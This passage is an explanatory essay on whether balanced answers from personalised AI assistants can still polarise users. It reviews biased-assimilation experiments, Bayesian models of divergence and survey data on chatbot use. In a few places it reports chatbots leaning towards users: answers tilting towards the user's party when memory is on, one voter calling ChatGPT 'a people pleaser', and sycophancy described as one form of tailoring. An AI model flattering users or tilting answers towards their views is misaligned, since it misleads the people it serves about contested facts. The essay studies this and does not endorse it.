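# Will personalised AI assistants polarise their users, even when each answer is balanced? What biased assimilation predicts

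## What is the claim, and what would count as polarisation?

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence for one's own view as stronger than equally good evidence against it. For example, a supporter of gun control reads two studies of similar quality, one finding that gun control saves lives and one finding that it does not, and sees flaws mainly in the second. The best-known experiment on the subject, from 1979, reported that people's views were further apart after they read the same mixed evidence.

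People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about candidates, taxes and immigration, and at least some of the chatbots' makers try to keep the answers even-handed. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), quoted in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), OpenAI undertakes to "monitor bias in our models to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral". If the 1979 result is right, that kind of neutrality may not be enough to prevent polarisation.

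### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the pessimistic case runs as follows.

1. People judge mixed evidence in a biased way, accepting what fits their view and picking holes in the rest.
2. Having judged it that way, they move further towards the side they began on.
3. An assistant that gives balanced answers supplies mixed evidence.
4. People consult the assistant again and again, and the small movements add up.
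5. So users who began on opposite sides drift apart, although no single answer favoured either of them.

The second step does not follow from the first. Someone who gives opposing evidence half the weight it deserves still gives it some weight. A voter who has only ever heard the case for rent control may find the arguments against it weak and still become slightly less sure, because the arguments were new. Biased judgement slows the voter's change of mind but does not reverse it.

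Step 4 claims both that users ask about the same topic repeatedly and that the resulting shifts in their views add up. Even if a user asks about rent control every week, the tenth balanced answer will mostly repeat the first nine, and a user whose view shifted after the first may have nothing left to react to.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about balanced news in a September 2012 New York Times article, which the Benton Institute's *Breaking Up the Echo* summarises. He noted that like-minded people who talk mostly to each other tend to end up with more extreme versions of what they already thought. He argued that presenting competing positions side by side, the obvious remedy, may not help and is likely to make polarisation worse among people with firm convictions. *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, a later paper by the economist Edward Glaeser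 and Sunstein, offers two explanations. People may rationally believe the part of a message that agrees with them and disbelieve the part that does not, or the same message may bring back very different memories in different readers.

Sunstein's condition about firm convictions matters more for chatbots than it did for newspapers. Several of the voters NPR interviewed used chatbots for minor races at the bottom of the ballot, which get little news coverage. A person who has never heard of either candidate for county auditor has little prior opinion for a balanced answer to harden. The argument applies to questions on which people have already made up their minds, which may not be the ones they ask most often.

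Sunstein also proposed a remedy. He argued that people reconsider when unwelcome information comes from a "surprising validator", a source they identify with or usually agree with. An assistant that a user has come to trust could conceivably serve as one, provided it sometimes disagrees with the user.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend heavily on the wording of the question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the share of US adults who have done so between 8% and 40%. The low figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, which asked about one set of elections and what people were doing at the time. Van Green (2026) reported it in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election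 Information*. The Princeton piece links instead to a different Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which has no election figure. That report found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 13% use them to get news.

The Princeton authors credit the 40% to the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. A broad question readily produces a number of that size. In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked people about using chatbots to learn about politics in general. *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that roughly 56% never do this, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally.

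Because the argument concerns repeated use, how often people use chatbots matters more than the total number who do. An earlier Verasight poll, *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), found that 14% of adults used chatbots to learn about politics several times a week and another 10% did so once a week. So in the autumn of 2025, perhaps a quarter of adults were consulting one often enough that small shifts in their views could add up. Getting news from chatbots is also becoming more common, though from a low base. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did and only 1% preferred to get their news that way.

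What people ask for matters too. The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) says that, of the 8% in Pew's October survey, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Many more people see AI-written text without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

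### Three ways a balanced assistant could reinforce a view

The worry usually combines two claims that seem to conflict, that the assistant reinforces what its users already think and that each of its answers is balanced. A balanced answer is a single reply that gives the main sides of a question comparable space, strength and tone. Such a reply favours neither side, so if users' views harden anyway, something else must be the cause. There are three possible causes, and the effect of tariffs will serve as the example for each.

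In Reading A, the push towards polarisation comes from the reader. Everyone who asks how tariffs have affected the country gets the same balanced answer. A supporter of tariffs dwells on the passage about new factory orders and finds the passage about consumer prices unconvincing, while an opponent does the reverse. This is Sunstein's case with a chatbot in place of the newspaper, and personalisation plays no role.

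On reading B, the answers themselves differ. Each passes a balance check, but its emphasis, order or confidence leans towards the user. The supporter's version opens with the factory orders and states them without hedging, while the opponent's opens with prices and says that "some economists" report the factory orders. Both versions cover both points, and a rater who saw only one might well call it fair. The lean shows up when someone compares the two or averages over many such pairs.

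Reading B depends on tailoring, meaning any change in an answer caused by what the assistant knows or infers about the user's views. The assistant may know those views because the user has just stated them, or because of memory, the feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. The Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT users' own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections and found that answers leaned slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, described the same worry to NPR, that a chatbot might select material that persuades people further in the direction they were already leaning.

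Tailoring is easy to confuse with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user. Sycophancy towards a user's political views is one form of tailoring, but an assistant can also tailor its answers by giving a convinced supporter a fuller account of the opposing case, because the supporter is likely to have missed it. Evidence that answers differ between users therefore does not show whether those answers favour or challenge each user's views.

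Under reading C, every answer is balanced, but users select which facts they hear about by asking one-sided questions. One user asks which firms have closed because of the tariffs, and another asks which factories have opened. A fair reply to the first would name some firms and point out where there were other causes, but it would still leave the user knowing a good deal about closures and nothing about openings.

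Real conversations mix these readings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude supplied the voter guides she had asked for, which is a pure case of reading C. She also wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the top two in a mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. That reply served her goal but would fail any balance check. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR followed through his ballot, told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican except where the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT, which Johnson called "a people pleaser", had offered to assess candidates by criteria of his choosing. When it does so, the tilt in the result comes partly from his criteria and partly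 from how ChatGPT interprets them.

Only reading A requires biased assimilation. Under B or C, even a perfectly fair-minded person would drift, because the material that reached them was lopsided. Proof that assistants lean towards their users would therefore not confirm biased assimilation, and disproving biased assimilation would not rule out polarisation by assistants. The remedies also differ. Developers can reduce a lean in the answers by measuring it and training against it. If the problem is one-sided questions, the assistant would have to volunteer information the user did not ask for. If reading A is correct, more careful balancing will not help, because the balanced answer itself starts the process.

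### What would count as polarisation

People use "polarisation" to mean at least four things. The first is individual extremity, where a person's view moves away from the middle of the scale. The second is the gap between the average views of people who began on opposite sides. The third is a wider spread of views across the whole population. The fourth is dislike of the other side, which researchers often measure by asking how warmly people feel towards their opponents. This dislike can rise while opinions on policy stay the same.

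An invented example shows how the first three differ. Four users rate a proposed charge for driving into the city centre, from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). Ana and Ben begin against it, and Carla and Dev begin in favour. All four then spend a month asking an assistant about it.

| | Before | Everyone moves up by 1 | The camps move apart | Outer two move out, inner two move in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
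| Ana | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gap between the camps' averages | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average distance from the midpoint | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When everyone moves up by one point, the assistant has influenced its users but not polarised them. The camps' averages go from 3 and 7 to 4 and 8, so the gap stays at 4. A researcher who had recruited only Carla and Dev would have seen two supporters become more extreme and might have reported polarisation, even though Ana and Ben had moved up by the same amount.

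In the next column, the averages go from 3 and 7 to 2 and 8. The gap grows from 4 to 6, and the other two measures also rise, as the five-step argument predicts. In the last column, the spread widens but the gap between the camps does not change, because Ben and Carla moved to the middle as Ana and Dev moved outwards.

The gap between camps best fits the claim, since the claim is about people on opposite sides. Divergence means that this gap widens, and convergence means that it narrows. Attitude polarisation is a narrower term, which means that people on opposite sides move further apart after seeing *the same* evidence. Strictly, only reading A can produce it. If Ana and Dev drift apart because they received different answers or asked different questions, that is divergence. It may matter just as much to the city they live in, but the 1979 experiment was about attitude polarisation.

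Even a widening gap could have causes other than the assistant. Opinions often move apart during an election campaign whether or not people use a chatbot, so users have to be compared with similar people who did not use one or, to isolate the effect of personalisation, with similar people who used one that knew nothing about them.

Confidence is another separate matter. Batista feared that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Dev could stay at 8 all month and end it far surer of his 8. The figures in the table would not show this change, though it might make him harder to persuade later.

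## Does mixed evidence push people further towards the view they began with?

The pessimistic case rests on an experiment that the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran at Stanford University in the late 1970s. They predicted that supporters and opponents of the death penalty would each judge the same mixed research in their own favour, and that both groups would end up holding their views more strongly. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reported both effects. Later researchers have repeatedly found the biased judging, but they have had much more trouble finding the two groups moving further apart, partly because of how the 1979 experiment measured change and partly because it had no comparison group.

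### The 1979 experiment

Guess and Coppock (2018) later repeated Lord and colleagues' experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and described the original procedure and results in an online appendix. Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 undergraduates in class, asking whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime and whether they thought the research backed their opinion. They then chose 48 students whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 in favour of the death penalty and 24 against.

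All 48 participants read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One method compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding so that, across the whole group, neither finding had the advantage of a better method.

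Each student first read a card stating only one study's finding, and marked on a scale from -8 to 8 how far it had changed their views on the death penalty and on whether it deters. A second card described the study's method and set out criticisms of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and marked the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps for the other study.

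Both groups showed biased assimilation, rating the study that supported their view above the one that contradicted it. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for how well it was done, and the study that found none -1.6, a gap of 3.1 points. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave the one that found deterrence -2.1 and the one that found none -0.3, a gap of 1.8 points. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern, with gaps of 3.2 points for supporters and 2.2 for opponents.

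The students' reports of how their own views had changed looked like this.

| Average reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding only: study showing deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Finding only: study showing no deterrence | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Finding only: both studies together | +0.6 | -0.5 |
| With method and criticisms: study showing deterrence | +0.8 | -0.9 |
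| With method and criticisms: study showing no deterrence | +0.7 | -0.8 |
| With method and criticisms: both studies together | +1.5 | -1.7 |

The result in the last row made the paper famous. The top two rows, which have had far less attention, show that when students knew only what a study had found, both camps moved towards the finding. Supporters of the death penalty became slightly less supportive after reading that it does not deter crime, and opponents became slightly less opposed after reading that it does. Each camp reported moving further towards its original view only after reading about a study's methods and criticisms of them, and this happened with both studies.

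Supporters and opponents moved somewhat further apart even at the finding-only stage. Supporters moved 1.3 points towards their own view after the welcome finding and 0.7 points back after the unwelcome one, which left them 0.6 further in favour. Opponents ended 0.5 further against. Both camps gave the unwelcome finding some weight but gave the welcome one more, which is enough to widen the gap. Mixed evidence could therefore push people apart even if unwelcome evidence never strengthens anyone's original view. Researchers call that strengthening backlash, or backfire, and most of the later argument has been about it.

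### Asking people how far they have moved

The figures in the table all show self-reported change, meaning that the researchers asked students how far they thought their views had moved. A direct measure would instead ask for each student's view before and after the experiment and take the difference.

People can report that their view has changed when it has not. For example, an opponent of the death penalty might write a paragraph criticising a study that found that it deters crime. If she is then asked how the study changed her view, she may mark "more against" to say that it did not impress her, even though her opinion of the death penalty is the same as it was that morning.

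Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies in which people read essays on the death penalty or affirmative action. On both topics, readers favoured the essays that agreed with them. When asked how their views had changed, they reported no polarisation on affirmative action but some on the death penalty, and people with extreme views generally reported more of it there. The researchers found no polarisation when they compared views from before and after the reading. They also tested whether people who said their views had hardened wrote especially strong essays afterwards, and found that they did not.

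Guess and Coppock list several other replications in their appendix, including Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto's 1997 work on scientific findings about stereotypes, and report that no replication using a direct measure has found attitude polarisation.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, reached a slightly different conclusion. They distinguished people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who begin with no position and arrive at a moderate one. Someone who goes from neutral to mildly opposed has only formed an opinion, but a researcher who counts every step away from the middle of the scale would record it as polarisation. Kuhn and Lao concluded that the hardening of an existing view is "a real but infrequent outcome of exposure to mixed evidence". That is compatible with the other results, since a few people can harden while their side's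 average stays the same. They also argued that people change their views because they think about the topic, not because of the new evidence. If so, a student who only wrote an essay about the death penalty might have shifted as much as one who read two studies of it.

Direct measures have a weakness too. Lord and colleagues picked students with strong views, and someone who already answers 7 on a seven-point scale cannot give a higher answer later, even if her view becomes more extreme. She can report that shift if she is asked how her view has changed. Finding no polarisation with a direct measure is therefore stronger evidence when the scale leaves people room to become more extreme.

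### The missing comparison group

Guess and Coppock think the main flaw in the 1979 design was the lack of a control condition. All 48 students read both studies, in varying order. No one read evidence from only one side, something inconclusive, or nothing at all, so the experiment can't show what the students would have said without the mixed evidence.

Switching to a direct measure does not fix this. Suppose a student usually answers 6 out of 7 but happened to answer 7 in the classroom survey. The 7 helps her qualify for the experiment, and a few weeks later she will probably answer 6 again, whatever she has read in between. In a group selected for strong answers, this drift back towards normal, called regression to the mean, looks like moderation and could conceal real polarisation. Randomly assigning people to different evidence avoids the problem, because every group should drift back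 by about the same amount.

The two criticisms are separate, though both cast doubt on the same headline number. A researcher could use a direct measure and still have no control group, as in a simple before-and-after study. Guess and Coppock cared most about having randomly assigned groups, and they say that once they had them, the choice of measure made no difference to their conclusion about the death penalty.

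### Three experiments with random assignment

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, each on a different issue. In each experiment, they asked people their opinions in an earlier survey, sorted the respondents into supporters and opponents, and then randomly assigned them different information.

The gun-control experiment took place in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. A third of them read about an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence. Another third read the same text with the finding reversed, and the rest read neither.

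In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people recruited online each watched two videos. Depending on the group, both videos argued for a higher minimum wage, both argued against it, or one argued each way. A placebo group watched videos about routine legal requirements instead. The presenters included Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, who argued for an increase, and the economist Antony Davies, who argued against it.

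The third experiment used the death-penalty materials from 1979 with updated dates and graphics. Each of 686 people read two reports. Each report presented evidence that the death penalty reduces crime, evidence that it increases crime, or inconclusive evidence, which made six possible pairs. The participant numbers here for the minimum wage and the death penalty come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects small errors in the article without changing its conclusions.

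One of the six death-penalty groups, of 118 people, read the same mixture of studies as the Stanford students. Both sides gave the study that supported their view a higher rating for quality, by 3.2 points among the 50 supporters of the death penalty and 2.8 points among the 68 opponents. When asked how their views had changed, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points against. These reported shifts were larger than in 1979, perhaps because people answered with on-screen sliders. Apart from this difference, Guess and Coppock call the results "astonishingly close to the original".

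In 1979, students who had seen only a study's findings reported moving towards them, even when the findings contradicted their view. This did not repeat in the new group. After seeing only the findings of a study that contradicted their view, supporters did not report becoming less supportive (+0.2), and opponents did not report becoming less opposed (-0.4). The 1979 result came from only 24 students on each side, so it is weak evidence.

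Guess and Coppock would have confirmed attitude polarisation if they had looked only at self-reported change in that group, but comparing that group with the others led them to a different conclusion. Their estimates below show how much opinions changed in response to information for or against a policy, relative to the comparison group in each experiment. The death penalty figures are per report read.

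| Effect on views | Supporters, information in favour | Supporters, information against | Opponents, information in favour | Opponents, information against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control: share backing stricter laws | +1 point | -7 points | +2 points | -3 points |
| Gun control: scale combining several policies | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Minimum wage: preferred amount | +$1.40 | -$1.70 | +$0.60 | -$0.70 |
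| Minimum wage: support for a rise (1 to 7) | +0.35 | -0.48 | +0.77 | -0.13 |
| Death penalty: support (1 to 7) | +0.01 | -0.33 | +0.07 | -0.04 |
| Death penalty: belief that it reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.12 | -0.36 | +0.31 | -0.20 |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 are in the direction of the information, counting one that is negative but rounds to zero. The exception, for gun-control supporters who read evidence against gun control, is well within the margin of error. Eleven of the 24 are statistically significant. Most of the gun-control effects are tiny. Guess and Coppock attribute this partly to timing, since people may have been hard to move in any direction during a national argument about guns.

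The same estimates can show whether people gave welcome information more weight. If they did, supporters would have responded more to information in favour, and opponents more to information against. On the minimum wage and the death penalty, the opposite happened in seven of the eight possible comparisons. The limits of the scale may again be part of the reason. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw one video from each side averaged 6.3 out of 7, which left them little room to become more supportive. Another question let people name any minimum wage from nothing to $25, which left room to move in both directions. On that question, welcome and unwelcome videos had effects of similar size.

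### What the mixed evidence itself did

A balanced answer most resembles the conditions in which people got one item from each side. Guess and Coppock focus on the effects of one-sided information, but their regressions also let us compare people who got both sides with people who got nothing persuasive.

Compared with the placebo videos, a mixed pair of videos raised the preferred minimum wage by about $0.60 among opponents and $0.49 among supporters. Compared with two inconclusive reports, a mixed pair of reports on the death penalty added 0.30 points to opponents' belief that it reduces crime and 0.28 points to supporters' belief. In both cases, opponents and supporters moved in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changed.

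On the other two questions, the camps again moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. The gap in support for raising the minimum wage widened by about 0.3 points out of 7, and the gap in support for the death penalty by about 0.1. Chance could easily produce either change. But the groups are too small to rule out a slight widening, and the worry about chatbots is that slight effects might add up. These results count heavily against a large divergence after one exposure to mixed evidence, but much less against a small one.

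Opinion was also clearly more spread out in one mixed group than in the placebo group. Among people who saw the two older presenters argue opposite sides of the minimum wage, the standard deviation of support was 2.1, against 1.6 in the placebo group, and that of the preferred minimum wage was $4.28, against $2.77. Both differences are statistically significant. The other three mixed groups showed smaller increases or none. Guess and Coppock note that backlash would widen the spread, but so would everyone moving with the evidence, if some people moved further than others.

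Sunstein worried about people with firm convictions, and the experiments offer some evidence on them too. Guess and Coppock separately analysed people whose initial views on the minimum wage were in the top or bottom quarter. Two videos against a rise lowered that group's preferred minimum wage by $1.54, and two in favour raised it by $0.71. The only subgroup with a hint of backlash was people who said gun control mattered little to them. The theories predict the reverse, and the result disappeared once Guess and Coppock allowed for the number of tests they had run.

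Guess and Coppock caution that some individuals may have moved against the evidence even though the average moved with it, and that people who take paid surveys may try harder to be accurate than people arguing with a neighbour. They also suspect that new evidence could still push opposing sides further apart where they routinely insult each other. A chatbot's answer, read in private and usually polite, is closer to the conditions of their experiments than to a hostile argument.

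### Disliking evidence and still moving with it

How people rate evidence is a separate matter from whether it changes their opinion. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, reviewed the older research on resistance to unwelcome information and found that more recent work tended to call it into question. Guess and Coppock cite them to support the claim that people can update their beliefs on evidence they rate as low in quality.

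In the book draft *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) uses an invented Thanksgiving dinner to show how an argument can make someone dislike the speaker and still partly persuade them. An uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border, which infuriates his progressive relative. Her liking for him falls from 90 out of 100 to 8, and her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1. Yet her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of what he said about security threats persuaded her. Coppock attributes the small backlash over the wall to a group cue: she now associates the wall even more strongly with people she dislikes. A chatbot's answer would carry a similar cue if the user thought the chatbot belonged to the other side.

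He backs this up with an experiment. He and two colleagues had people read an opinion article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax, and compared them with people who had not read it. They ran the experiment once with about 1,000 Americans recruited online and once with policy professionals such as congressional staff and journalists. Republicans were much keener on the flat tax than Democrats to begin with. In both samples, Republicans and Democrats who read the article moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale.

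Coppock puts the usual effect of an article or video advertisement lower, at about five percentage points. Between a third and a half of that effect remains after ten days. Guess and Coppock followed people up over the same period on the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no delayed backlash. If a balanced answer shifts a user's view, much of that shift has probably faded ten days later, which weakens the idea that small shifts simply add up.

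### The evidence for bias and for backlash

None of this casts doubt on biased assimilation. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) examines how people respond to arguments they dislike. In the first experiment, 54 students read short arguments on both sides of seven issues, including the death penalty, abortion and adoption by gay couples. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion. The instructions told students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

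On five of the seven issues, students with clear views rated arguments against their position about half as strong as arguments for it. They also took longer to read the opposing arguments. Later in the session they had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about each conclusion, and on the same five issues they wrote far more refutations when the conclusion went against their beliefs. The exceptions were the execution of minors and police checks on blood alcohol.

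Edwards and Smith's explanation is that an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader then deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, which takes time. Readers don't do this when the argument fits their beliefs. This account might explain why the Stanford students' reports changed after the second card, which gave them criticisms they did not have to think up themselves. If so, a chatbot that attaches careful caveats to every study it cites could be giving each reader reasons to dismiss the unwelcome ones. But the 2014 participants reported moving apart before they had read any criticisms, so the idea needs to be tested separately.

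Edwards and Smith also describe polarisation as a "logical consequence" of the bias in ratings, but Guess and Coppock's results contradict this claim. The 54 students in the experiment were not asked whether their opinions had changed after reading the arguments.

The broadest evidence for the rating bias comes from *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 51 American experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. In each, researchers gave people closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics, such as two studies with the same method but opposite results. The average correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, a moderate effect that is hard to dismiss as chance across so many experiments. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally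 biased.

Ditto and colleagues excluded studies that measured only a general attitude, such as support for the death penalty after reading about it. A difference in such attitudes might reflect reasonable updating from different starting beliefs. Excluding these studies makes their analysis a better test of biased assimilation, but it also means that their results, from 18,000 participants, provide no evidence on whether mixed information polarises people.

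Some experiments have found backlash. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, whose work is included in Guess and Coppock's literature survey, reported in 2010 that corrections in mock news articles about Iraqi weapons could strengthen the false belief. A later attempt to replicate this failed, and only one of 36 versions of the same design on other issues produced backlash. A result on vaccines has held up better. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern in 2015. Jack Zhou reported that some messages about climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans.

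These findings show that backlash can happen, but they concern messages that argue for one side, whereas a balanced answer gives readers on each side something they can welcome. Support for the claim that mixed evidence moves people in opposite directions still comes mainly from people's own reports of how their views changed.

### Considering the opposite

Lord and Lepper returned to the subject with Preston five years after the original experiment. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), they argued that people judge evidence unfairly because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. For example, someone who likes a study's conclusion does not consider how its method would have looked if the results had been the opposite.

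In two experiments with 150 participants, Lord and colleagues compared two instructions for reducing bias. One experiment dealt with new evidence on social issues and the other with how people check their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite. For the evidence on social issues, this meant asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the contrary result. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did.

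This is probably because people who judge evidence in a biased way already believe they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. A chatbot could apply the same idea by asking a supporter of tariffs whether he would trust the figures on factory orders if they had fallen. The 1984 results suggest that this would reduce his bias more than a reminder to keep an open mind.

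## Can the same evidence drive careful reasoners apart?

Some economists, psychologists and philosophers argue that two people who follow the rules of probability exactly can read the same balanced report and move in opposite directions, provided they already disagree about a background question, such as which kind of study to trust. On this view, people who rate unwelcome studies harshly and then move further apart may not be reasoning badly. If they are right, polarisation could depend on what users believe about the evidence and its source, and making users more fair-minded would not prevent it.

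### One balanced report, two directions

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, and is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 60% sure that the death penalty deters murder has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. To update them, she divides how likely the evidence would be if the death penalty did deter murder by how likely it would be if it did not. She then multiplies her old odds by the result, called the likelihood ratio, to get her new odds. A ratio above 1 makes her more confident, a ratio below 1 makes her less confident, and a ratio of 1 leaves her confidence unchanged.

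Suppose this person, Ruth, asks an assistant about deterrence. The assistant describes a before-and-after study that found a deterrent effect and a comparison of neighbouring states that found none. Ruth thinks before-and-after studies get the right answer 80% of the time and state comparisons only 60%. For her, the study that supports her view has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and the one that contradicts it has a ratio of 40/60, or 2/3. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 4, which makes her 80% sure.

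Omar is 40% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and he trusts the two methods the other way round. His ratios are 60/40 and 20/80, so his odds fall from 2/3 to 1/4 and he ends up 20% sure. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 60, even though both counted the unwelcome study against their view and did the arithmetic correctly.

Whether whole camps move apart is a separate question. Suppose half of each camp trusts the same method as Ruth, and the other half trusts the same method as Omar.

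| | Trusts more | Sure of deterrence before | Sure of deterrence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Before-and-after studies | 60% | 80% |
| Another supporter | State comparisons | 60% | 36% |
| Omar | State comparisons | 40% | 20% |
| Another opponent | Before-and-after studies | 40% | 64% |

Supporters now average 58% and opponents 42%, so the gap between the camps has shrunk from 20 points to 16. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) call it pairwise polarisation when two individuals move apart and population polarisation when whole camps do. Whole camps move apart only if something makes people on each side tend to trust the evidence that suits them.

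Trust in a method cannot explain the 1979 results, because Lord and colleagues balanced the two methods across the two findings. A rational explanation must involve a background question other than which method to trust.

### Why background beliefs line up with opinions

Benoît and Dubra raise the question of why places adopt the death penalty. If they adopt it because murders are already rising, a later fall is good evidence that it deters murder. If they adopt it for political reasons, murders would probably have fallen anyway, so a rise counts against it.

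In their example, two readers start out 50% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Reader A thinks there is a 17.1% chance that places adopt it because of rising murders, and reader B puts this at 1.3%. Both then learn of a study in which murders rose in one place after adoption and fell in another. A is now 50.1% sure of deterrence and B 47.9%. A second study with the same mixed result takes A to 53.0% and B to 46.2%.

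The two readers interpreted the first study differently, which made one a mild supporter and the other a mild opponent. The second study pushed them further apart, because each interpreted it the same way they had interpreted the first. On this theory, people tend to polarise when they get more of the kind of evidence that formed their opinions, and those with the strongest opinions polarise most. Evidence of an unfamiliar kind should not divide the camps, because people's reactions to it have little to do with how they formed their opinions.

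Benoît and Dubra find some support in a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which people read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on heightened alert for three minutes. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became more convinced that it was not. As the theory predicts, people moved towards "safe" if they cared more that the safeguards had worked, and the other way if they cared more that the breakdown had happened. Familiarity might also explain why Miller and colleagues found self-reported polarisation on the death penalty but not on affirmative action, if their readers knew the arguments about affirmative action less well.

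Benoît and Dubra warn against reading too much into this support, because those experiments weren't designed to test their theory. Guess and Coppock's findings are a bigger problem for the theory, because mixed evidence on the death penalty, a familiar topic, widened the gap little or not at all. The theory shows that careful reasoners could polarise, but the polarisation it is meant to explain appears mainly when people report how far their own views have moved.

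Benoît and Dubra recommend getting people to agree on the background question before giving them more evidence on the main one, which an assistant could do. If it first convinced Omar that before-and-after studies are the better kind, he would rise to 64% and Ruth to 80%, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 16.

### Which beliefs make divergence possible

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out more generally when two careful reasoners can diverge. They assumed that the reasoners agree on how the evidence comes about and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends directly only on the answer to the disputed question, both reasoners must move in the same direction. They can diverge if something else also affects the evidence directly, such as researchers' prejudices.

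The same condition applies to convergence, meaning that one person becomes more confident while the other becomes less so. Anyone who accepts that mixed evidence can rationally draw opponents together in this way must therefore accept that it can also rationally drive them apart. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random for the structures that allow divergence, it occurred in between 5% and 12% of cases.

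In one of their examples, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is 20% sure that it deters murder, and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the truth if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong. Two studies will therefore disagree 18% of the time if the experts are right and half the time if they are wrong. So when Alice sees two studies that disagree, she suspects that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably reject deterrence, her confidence in it rises to 88%. By the same reasoning, Bob's falls to 12%.

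An assistant could easily settle Alice and Bob's disagreement about what most experts think, because that is a matter of fact. If both learned that the experts believe in deterrence, the same two studies would lower Alice to 59% and Bob to 8%, and the gap would narrow from 60 points to 51. The example also assumes that expert opinion is not in itself a guide to the truth, which is hard to accept. Jern and colleagues present the example as a possible explanation of the 1979 results and do not claim that the students reasoned this way.

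To test whether people reason like this, the researchers gave 417 people recruited online a medical puzzle with no political content. The puzzle involved four diseases in two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one group, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a much rarer one in the other class. The result for the rare disease was probably a mistake, so participants should have become surer of their first judgement.

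When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a comparison group whose tests named only the class of disease. Without that question, the most common response in the first group was to become less certain (40%), which was wrong. People's background beliefs affected whether they became more or less certain, but many people did not follow the rule.

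### Is it reasonable to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

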